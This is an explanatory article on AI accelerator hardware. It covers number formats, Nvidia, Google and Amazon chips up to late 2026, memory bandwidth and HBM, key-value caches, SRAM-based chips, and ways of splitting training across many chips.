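The first TPU was impractical for training because it had no floating-point arithmetic, too little memory bandwidth and no direct links to other TPUs. Google announced a second version in May 2017 that fixed all three problems. It replaced the single large grid with two floating-point grids of 128 × 128 cells. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, delivered about 700 GB/s, twenty times as much as before. The chip peaked at 46 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and a third version in 2018 reached 123 trillion.

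In the same month Nvidia announced the V100, the first GPU with Tensor Cores. A Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third in a single instruction. Ordinary units would read three numbers for each of the 64 multiply-adds this takes, or 192 in all, while a Tensor Core reads each of the 48 numbers in the three matrices once. The GPU therefore spends less of its energy on instructions and moving data, and more on arithmetic. The V100's Tensor Cores took 16-bit inputs and kept running sums in 32 bits.

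The V100 had 640 Tensor Cores, with a combined peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, about six times the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's previous chip, the P100. Nvidia also kept the ordinary units, so existing CUDA programs still ran. *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents GPUs as general parallel processors that, unlike TPUs, have the same memory bottleneck as CPUs. That description fits the K80 better than any data-centre GPU Nvidia has released since 2017, though a Tensor Core works on much smaller blocks than a TPU's grid.

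### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign. A few bits store an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the remaining bits store a fraction, which sets how precisely the number is stored.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | An update disappears if it is smaller than about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1 part in 34 million |
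| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1 part in 4,000 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1 part in 500 |
| FP8 (one of two common types) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1 part in 32 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 part in 8 |

Shorter number formats reduce the data a chip has to fetch and let designers fit many more multipliers into the same area. A multiplier combines every fraction bit of one number with every fraction bit of the other, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. That takes 24 × 24, or 576, combinations for FP32 and 8 × 8, or 64, for bfloat16. The rest of the circuit shrinks less, so the total area falls by less than a factor of nine.

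FP16's narrow range causes problems in training. Gradients are often tiny, and any value below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero, so the weights that depend on it stop updating. Developers get around this with loss scaling, in which they multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, making every gradient larger by the same factor, and then divide the gradients by that constant before updating the weights. If the constant is too large, some gradients exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504 and the step fails.

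Google's engineers designed bfloat16 to avoid the problem. It has the same exponent as FP32, and so the same range, but fewer fraction bits. Small updates are therefore more likely to be rounded away than in FP16. The optimiser prevents this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

8-bit numbers have too little range and precision to be used alone. The software has to multiply each matrix, or each block of a matrix, by a scaling factor that moves its values into the range the format can store. Developers also keep sensitive steps at higher precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications and 16-bit or longer numbers for steps such as normalisation and attention. In tests on smaller models, DeepSeek found a loss of accuracy below 0.25%.

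A 4-bit format has only 16 codes, for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Small blocks of numbers therefore share a scaling factor, with 16 numbers to a block in Nvidia's NVFP4 and 32 in MXFP4, an open industry format. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, the scaling factor is 0.005, because 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. A weight of 0.0123 then becomes 2.46, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.010, an error of 19%. In a trained network, many such errors partly cancel when a layer adds up its products. During training, they also distort the gradients, and this distortion can build up over thousands of steps, so 4-bit training is newer and harder than 4-bit inference.

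### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the company's progress from the K20X of 2012, which could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100 of 2022, which could perform 4,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work each, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 |
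| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Better manufacturing contributed the least apart from sparsity. Four generations of smaller transistors gave a factor of 2.5, and designers found the other 400.

A program gets the total gain only if it can use all four. Sparsity means that the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the H100 reaches its doubled speed only if the developer has set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, which developers rarely do in training. On 32-bit numbers the H100's peak is 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 17 times the K20X's. A developer who went from 32-bit training in 2012 to bfloat16 on an H100 gained a factor of about 250. The power limit also tripled, from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 watts for the H100.

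Peak figures at different precisions therefore can't be compared directly, because an 8-bit operation is far less work for the chip than a 32-bit one and gives a rougher answer. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has five peaks for matrix multiplication in NVIDIA's own specifications:

| Number format | Peak of one Rubin GPU (quadrillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| TF32 (32 bits of storage, 10 fraction bits) | 2 |
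| FP16 or bfloat16 | 4 |
| FP8 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4, training | 35 |
| NVFP4, inference, with sparsity | 50 |

Rubin's peak speed is four times the H100's in bfloat16 and nearly nine times at 8 bits. The apparent fiftyfold improvement comes from comparing Rubin's figure of 50 quadrillion, which is for shorter numbers, with the H100's 16-bit peak of 0.989 quadrillion. Developers get most of Rubin's gain only if they can train or serve their models with short numbers.

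### The chips of late 2026

The table lists the main accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The third column puts them on one scale by giving each chip's peak speed times the number of bits per operation, divided by the same product for an H100. This correction is rough because it treats two 4-bit operations as equal to one 8-bit operation.

| Chip | Peak without sparsity (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Speed × bits, in H100s | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
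|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 (4-bit) or 17.5 (8-bit) | 8.8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t, for training | 12.6 (4-bit) | 3.2 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i, for inference | 10.1 (4-bit) | 2.6 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood | 4.6 (8-bit) | 2.3 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.52 (8-bit) | 1.3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |

Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in a rack of 72 GPUs, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. Rubin's memory is slower than Nvidia first promised; at the launch in January, Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 TB/s.

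Google's figures for the TPU 8t and 8i come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked both as coming soon, and the newest TPU that customers could rent was Ironwood, the seventh generation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That is about 2.5 H100s per chip, close to Ironwood's figure in the table.

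Google Cloud claims that a pod, or linked group, of TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood. The TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips and a peak of 121 quintillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, while an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and a peak of 42.5 quintillion at 8 bits. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the TPU 8t's matrix unit, so at 8 bits the pod would reach about 60 quintillion, or 1.4 times Ironwood's peak. Developers get the rest of the gain only by switching to 4-bit numbers. Each TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than an Ironwood chip, but the memory is 11.5% slower. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* attributes this to an effort to lower the cost per chip.

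Amazon's Trainium3 supports the MXFP8 and MXFP4 number formats, and AWS joins up to 144 of the chips in one system, according to its *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). In December 2026 Amazon added a separate chip for generating answers, the Trainium3SR, which keeps all its data in fast on-chip memory. Its next general chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports a target of ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed, up from six times a year earlier.

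### Performance per dollar

A faster chip lowers the cost of training only if its price rises by less than its speed. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined speed of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It measures speed in operations per second times bits per operation, the same correction as in the table above. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence range 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives this growth rate.

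Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to the H100, whose price hardly fell. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The first Blackwell model, the GB200, gave 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 gave 2.3 times. The 49% annual trend is a weak guide to the next three years because it is fitted to three years that contain one big jump, and the data end before Rubin's arrival. The longer record does show a similar pace. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times better per dollar, or about 49% a year over nine years.

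Google's and Amazon's chips score higher on this measure, at 5.9 times the H100 for Google's sixth-generation TPU and 4.4 times for Trainium2. Google and Amazon kept most of these chips, so Epoch AI counts what they paid manufacturers. The H100's price, however, includes Nvidia's profit, and an outside customer would not get a TPU at Google's cost. All of these figures use peak speeds.

### Demand and the hardware lottery

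For seven years Google saw no reason to build special hardware. It decided to build the TPU after a forecast showed how much arithmetic one product would need.

Nvidia added Tensor Cores for a data-centre market that it expected to grow, while gamers were paying for most of its research. Data centres brought in 7% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2016, when work on the V100 was probably under way. When Nvidia announced Tensor Cores, data centres accounted for $409 million of its $1.94 billion quarterly revenue, about a fifth. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, they accounted for $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, so Nvidia now has a strong reason to design for them.

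*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that chips also influence research. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Steinkraus and colleagues supplied an example in 2005, when they chose to run neural networks on the GPU because other methods suited it badly. Neural networks had fared poorly on CPUs for decades, and the same basic method succeeded once cheap parallel chips existed. Hooker worries that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything unusual.

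*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer, and suggests that optimising chips for it could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. This claim is harder to establish than the one about neural networks. The transformer does suit parallel chips, because it processes all the tokens of a training text together, while earlier recurrent networks processed them in order. But its inventors trained it in 2017 on P100s, which had no Tensor Cores, and it still translated better than its rivals. To show that the transformer won because of the hardware, someone would have to find a rival that does better on different hardware, and nobody has yet done so at a large scale.

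*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence what manufacturers build, by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available. Google's chips show some of this influence. The first TPU did not support sparse matrices because Google had no time to add this, but the TPU 8t has a separate unit for irregular memory access. Google designed the whole eighth generation with its research laboratory, Google DeepMind. In the TPU 8i, it replaced some of the older units with one that speeds up communication between cores when a model generates text. These changes serve models that Google already runs at a large scale. A method with few users has no comparable customer to pay for new circuits, so its supporters have to make it work on chips designed for something else.

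## Memory capacity and bandwidth

Most programs on Google's first TPU ran far below its peak speed because weights arrived too slowly from memory. Later accelerators have the same problem, since memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed for decades. Computer scientists call this the memory wall, a term William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995. Suppose a processor does one operation per clock cycle, finds 80% of its data in its cache, and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, the working memory outside the chip. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, the processor spends longer fetching than calculating, and a faster arithmetic unit won't help much.

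### Why arithmetic improved faster

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to 20 years of server hardware, including AI accelerators.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 30× |

Engineers can fit more arithmetic units on a chip by shrinking its transistors or using numbers with fewer bits, but they have less room to improve the route to memory. Data leaves the chip through connections along its edges, and a chip of a given size has space for only so many. The energy needed to send a bit depends mostly on how far it travels, so smaller transistors do little to reduce it. DRAM is also hard to shrink, because it stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough to read. The capacity of a DRAM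 die, a single piece of silicon, used to quadruple every three to six years. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), quadrupling from the 8-gigabit die of 2014 will take more than ten years.

Moving data also uses far more energy than calculating with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that reading 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes a few. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the energy needed for a read has barely changed. Ma and Patterson list a current module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers, as using 12 watts to deliver 51 GB/s, or about 1,900 picojoules for 64 bits. The same read takes about 200 picojoules from HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor.

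From Nvidia's H100 in 2022 to its Rubin chip, the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth narrowed slightly for training with 16-bit numbers and widened for training with 8-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth grew 2.4-fold every two years, while 16-bit speed doubled and 8-bit speed tripled. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing, because the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. But neural networks don't use 64-bit numbers, and Rubin is no faster at 64 bits than the H100.

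### How much arithmetic a chip needs per byte

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of FLOP it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. A simple formula, the roofline model, gives the highest speed the program can reach:

speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth limits a program that performs fewer FLOP per byte transferred than the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. Above that threshold, arithmetic speed is the limit. NVIDIA lists one Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 19.2 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its threshold is 4,000 ÷ 19.2, or about 208 FLOP per byte.

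| Number format | Peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Break-even, FLOP per byte | Break-even, FLOP per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 4 | 208 | 417 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 911 | 911 |
| NVFP4, training | 35 | 1,823 | 911 |

The last column accounts for shorter numbers taking fewer bytes to fetch. On the H100, the break-even point was about 590 FLOP per number at both 16 and 8 bits. To break even on Rubin, an 8-bit program has to use each number about one and a half times as often as on the H100.

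A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, which occupy 134 MB at 16 bits each, and processing one token takes 134 million FLOP. The chip has to read the weights only once for all the tokens it processes together, and each token adds 32 KB of inputs and outputs.

| Tokens processed together | FLOP | Bytes moved | FLOP per byte | Highest possible share of Rubin's 16-bit peak |
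|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 billion | 134 MB | 1 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 135 MB | 32 | 15% |
| 220 | 30 billion | 141 MB | 209 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 550 billion | 268 MB | 2,048 | 100% |

Training falls in the bottom row because the chip processes thousands of tokens at a time, well above the break-even point. These figures are upper limits, calculated as if the chip never had to fetch the same number twice. Its on-chip memory is too small to hold whole matrices, so the software must split them into blocks and order the work carefully to come close to these limits.

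### Generating text one token at a time

A language model answers a question in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once in a large matrix multiplication, much like the forward pass in training. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer. Each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip can process only one token at a time, as in the top row of the table.

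Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and fits on one Rubin GPU. To generate a token, the GPU has to read all 140 GB, which takes 7.3 milliseconds at 19.2 TB/s. The arithmetic takes 0.035 milliseconds at peak speed. The GPU can therefore generate at most 137 tokens per second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect of memory traffic on speed by running two small models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel CPU. The models have almost the same design and do the same amount of arithmetic, but BERT-Base processes all its tokens together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tried because it had to fetch far more data from memory for the same number of operations.

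Serving many users at once reduces the memory bandwidth needed per token, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. Speculative decoding can also reduce it. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, so each reading of the weights can produce several tokens. The checking preserves the large model's output probabilities, but poor guesses waste computation.

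### How HBM works

Chip makers have also raised the bandwidth itself. An HBM stack consists of 4 to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die that holds control circuits. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies to the base. The stack and the processor sit on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer carries 1,024 data connections to each stack, or 2,048 in the newest generation, compared with 32 for a memory chip on a gaming card. An ordinary circuit board can't fit so many wires into so little space, so the stacks have to be within millimetres of the processor. The short distance explains most of the energy saving over DDR5.

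The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data pins multiplied by the bits per second through each, divided by 8 to convert to bytes. For HBM3 this is 1,024 × 6.4 billion ÷ 8, or 819 GB/s. Ma and Patterson list six generations:

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB |
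| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB |

Bandwidth and capacity per stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both rose 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years, close to the long-run rate that Gholami and colleagues report for DRAM. Bandwidth and capacity per accelerator grew faster because designers also put more stacks around each processor. AMD's Fiji graphics processors, released in 2015, were the first chips to use HBM.

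| Chip | Year | HBM stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | Break-even at 16 bits, FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Fiji | 2015 | 4 | 4 GB | 0.5 TB/s | |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 4 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 139 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 5 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 156 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 8 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |

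The table lists the larger-memory version of the A100 and the original V100. Nvidia also sold the H200, an H100 with the same arithmetic speed but 141 GB of memory at 4.8 TB/s. It suited customers generating text, who had more arithmetic speed than they could use.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU shows how hard it is to raise memory bandwidth. At the standard speed of 8 gigabits per second per pin, eight HBM4 stacks would give 16.4 TB/s. Nvidia asked memory makers for more. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), its target rose from 13 TB/s in March 2025 to 22 TB/s in January 2026, which would take 10.7 gigabits per second per pin. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling to reach this speed and expected the first chips to reach about 20 TB/s. In September 2026 Nvidia lowered the figure on its product page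 to 19.2 TB/s, or 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, without giving a reason. Micron had announced volume production of an HBM4 stack for Rubin that runs at over 11 gigabits per second per pin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). Eight of those would have been enough for 22 TB/s, so a stack's advertised speed is evidently a poor guide to the speed of the finished GPU. AMD's competing MI455X is specified at 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s (Schilling, *Für Vera Rubin*, 2026).

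Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per GB/s of bandwidth, rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because tall stacks are hard to make and package. The price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, roughly halved on both measures between 2022 and 2025. A shortage raised the price of all memory in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

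### Saving memory in software

Training with the Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, plus memory for the activations, so developers use several methods to fit a model into less memory, each with a different drawback.

One way to reduce the memory needed for activations is to recalculate them, which adds a third to the arithmetic if the computer repeats the whole forward pass. In a network of 64 layers, the computer could store only every eighth layer's activations during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches a group of eight layers, the computer recalculates that group's activations from the nearest stored result, uses them, and discards them. It then holds about 16 layers' worth of activations at any time instead of 64. Developers can reduce the extra arithmetic by storing the results that take the most arithmetic, such as the outputs of matrix multiplications,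 and recalculating those that take little. Gholami and colleagues cite a method that reduces the memory for activations up to fivefold with 20% more arithmetic.

Recalculation does nothing for the 16 bytes per parameter. When several chips train a model together, the simplest arrangement gives each one a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The chips add up their gradients after each step, so that all the copies change in the same way. With 64 chips, this stores the same weights and optimiser state 64 times. ZeRO, the method from Microsoft, divides the parameters into 64 parts and makes each chip responsible for updating one part. It has three levels, shown here for a model with 10 billion parameters on 64 chips:

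| What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip | Data exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 GB | 1× |
| Optimiser state | 42 GB | 1× |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 22 GB | 1× |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 2.5 GB | 1.5× |

The first two levels of ZeRO add almost no communication. Without ZeRO, each chip already has to exchange gradients and receive the totals. With it, each chip receives the totals only for its own part of the weights, updates those weights, and sends them to the other chips, which comes to the same amount of data. At the third level, a chip no longer keeps a complete set of weights. It has to fetch each layer from the other chips in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, so it exchanges 50% more data. Gholami and colleagues credit ZeRO with training models eight times as large in the same memory, which matches the second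 level, where memory use approaches 2 bytes per parameter as the number of chips grows.

Developers can also store the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 GB, and Rubin could generate about 550 tokens per second for one user instead of 137. Lower precision reduces accuracy, but Patel and Singh describe methods that store weights in 3 or 4 bits with little loss, including one that can convert a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. Activations are harder to store at low precision because, in models with more than about 7 billion parameters, a few of the numbers that represent each token are often around 100 times larger than the rest. If the scaling factor is large enough to fit these outliers, most of the other values round to zero. The software can keep the outliers at 16 bits, or divide them by a constant and multiply the matching weights by the same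 constant, which leaves the result unchanged.

A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active weights for each token. For Mixtral 8x7B at 16 bits, these take up about 26 GB of the 93 GB in memory. But such models gain less from serving many users together. Mixtral sends each token to two of the eight experts in a layer, so in a batch of 32 tokens, each expert handles about eight. Each read of an expert's weights therefore serves about eight tokens instead of 32. DeepSeek's V3 model has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token, so in the same batch an average expert would handle one token. Ma and Patterson conclude that the mixture-of-experts design makes large models cheaper to train but harder to serve.

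### The memory that serving needs

A model that is answering questions has no gradients or optimiser state to store but, unlike in training, it needs memory for a key-value cache. In attention, the model turns each token into a key and a value, two short lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier value to use. Keys and values don't change once calculated, so the computer stores them in the cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

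Attention runs many such comparisons side by side, each in its own "head". Patel and Singh give the size of the cache for one user as

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B stores a key and a value for each token of a conversation. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 328 KB. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, needs 42.9 GB.

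One Rubin GPU has 148 GB left after storing the model's weights. The table shows how many users would fit if their caches could fill that space, and how quickly the GPU could serve them if it read memory at full speed.

| Tokens in each conversation | Cache per user | Users | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 110 | 15 ms | 7,300 |
| 131,072 | 42.9 GB | 3 | 14 ms | 210 |

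Serving 110 users with short conversations, instead of one user, raises the GPU's output about 50-fold. The GPU still spends four times as long reading memory as calculating, because at each step it has to read every user's cache as well as the weights. With long conversations, it runs out of memory after three users. *TileLens* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which adding users lets each read of the weights serve more of them but takes up more memory, until the memory is full.

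Model designers have therefore changed attention to shrink the cache. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the long conversation would need 344 GB, more than Rubin's memory. Sharing a single set among all the heads saves even more space but makes answers somewhat worse. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values into a shorter list and stores that. This makes the model more complicated, but the cache is about a tenth of the size it would be with separate sets, with no loss of quality according to Patel and Singh.

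Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the cache from one to the other, because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory. Operators can also move part of the data to the CPU's memory. On Nvidia's GH200, which joins a GPU to a CPU by a fast link, this adds 500% to the GPU's memory capacity but only 12.5% to its bandwidth, according to *DAK* (2026).

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, could hold the weights, since they don't change while a model is in use. Its promoters want to stack flash dies in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that such a stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, and match its reading speed while using up to twice the power. But flash takes microseconds to respond, delivers data in blocks of about 4 KB, and wears out after too many writes, so the cache would have to stay in HBM. *FlashAccel*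 (2026) proposes a GPU with both kinds of memory, though so far this is a research design.

### Chips that keep everything in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, instead put all the working memory on the processor. This memory is SRAM, the type used in the caches of ordinary processors, which stores each bit in a small circuit of about six transistors. It is very fast because data travels only a short distance, but it takes up chip area that could otherwise be used for arithmetic.

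Groq's chip, the LPU, has about 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, four times Rubin's. Its peak on 16-bit numbers is 188 trillion FLOP/s, so a workload needs only 2.4 FLOP per byte to reach that peak, compared with 208 on Rubin. Even when the LPU generates text for one user, at 1 FLOP per byte, its memory bandwidth allows more than 40% of its peak speed. The Cerebras WSE-3 uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, 57 times the area of an H100, which gives it 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s.

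Groq's LPU and Cerebras's wafer are both limited by their memory capacity. Patel and Singh report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 576 LPUs in nine racks. This system generates about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Its LPUs hold 132 GB in total, less than the model's 140 GB at 16 bits, so the weights must be stored in a shorter format. The key-value cache also needs memory. For a single conversation of 131,072 tokens with Llama 3 70B, it would fill 187 LPUs or nearly all of a Cerebras wafer's memory.

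Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough and point out that both companies later had to add external DRAM. They work for Google, whose chips rely on HBM, but the capacity figures support their view. For training, Cerebras attaches up to 1.2 million GB of external memory to its system.

Customers who value fast answers still pay for SRAM. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its founder and main engineers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a contract worth over $10 billion for Cerebras to supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity for running models until 2028. Nvidia now offers racks of Groq chips to use alongside Rubin GPUs, and projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters.

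## Joining thousands of chips into one computer

A single chip would take centuries to train a model like GPT-3 and couldn't store it, so developers divide a training run among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange data at every step, and as a developer adds more of them, the chips eventually spend most of their time waiting for one another. Faster links and larger batches let developers use more chips before this happens.

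### Four ways to divide the work

Several chips can share one matrix multiplication by dividing either the batch or the matrix, or each chip can do a different multiplication, from another layer or another expert. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that these four methods are the only ways to divide the work.

In data parallelism, which ZeRO improves on, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies exchange data only to add up their gradients before each weight update.

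Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several chips. If eight chips share a layer, each stores an eighth of the weights and calculates an eighth of the result. The chips must then exchange activations, about twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. They are mostly idle during these exchanges, because the next calculation needs the data.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different run of layers. Chips send activations only at the boundaries between these runs, which takes little bandwidth, but later chips must wait for earlier ones to finish. Developers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With *s* stages and *m* microbatches, each chip is idle for a share (*s* − 1) ÷ (*s* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For eight stages, that is 88% with one microbatch and 18% with 32. Small microbatches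 are less efficient to process, however, because the chip reads its weights from memory again for each one. To use the idle time, DeepSeek reordered the backward pass for its V3 model. Each chip first calculates the gradients that the previous stage needs, and leaves the gradients of its own weights for when it would otherwise be idle.

Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each layer, the chips send each token's activations to the chip that holds its chosen expert, so any chip may have to send data to any other.

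The amounts of data differ greatly. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to a model the size of Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. The model is divided eight ways and trained on batches of 4 million tokens. The last row assumes a mixture-of-experts model with the same depth and width that uses one expert per token.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Total data per step at 16 bits |
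|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients of all the weights | 2 TB |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations at every layer | 147 TB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between stages | 0.9 TB |
| Expert parallelism | Activations of tokens that change chips | 9 TB |

Developers combine the methods and put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. *LLM training*, a page of technical notes, describes a typical arrangement for Nvidia servers, with tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, and data parallelism across the rest of the cluster. In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues combined all three on 3,072 A100s and ran a model with 1 trillion parameters at 52% of peak speed. That figure, like their 45% for GPT-3, counts recalculated activations as useful work. Without them, the 52% falls to about 39%.

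### Adding up the gradients

Engineers call the operation that adds up the gradients an all-reduce. Suppose four chips hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same gradient. The first chip sends its 1 to the second, which adds 2 and passes on 3. The third adds 3 and passes on 6, and the fourth adds 4 to get the total, 10. Three more messages take the total back to the other chips. This takes six messages for four chips, or 2(*N* − 1) for *N* chips, and no method that passes on running sums can use fewer.

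A real model has billions of gradients, so the chips start different parts of the list in different places and keep all the links busy at once. Each chip then receives almost two numbers for every gradient it holds, however many chips take part. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives the resulting rule:

all-reduce time ≈ 2 × bytes of gradients ÷ link speed

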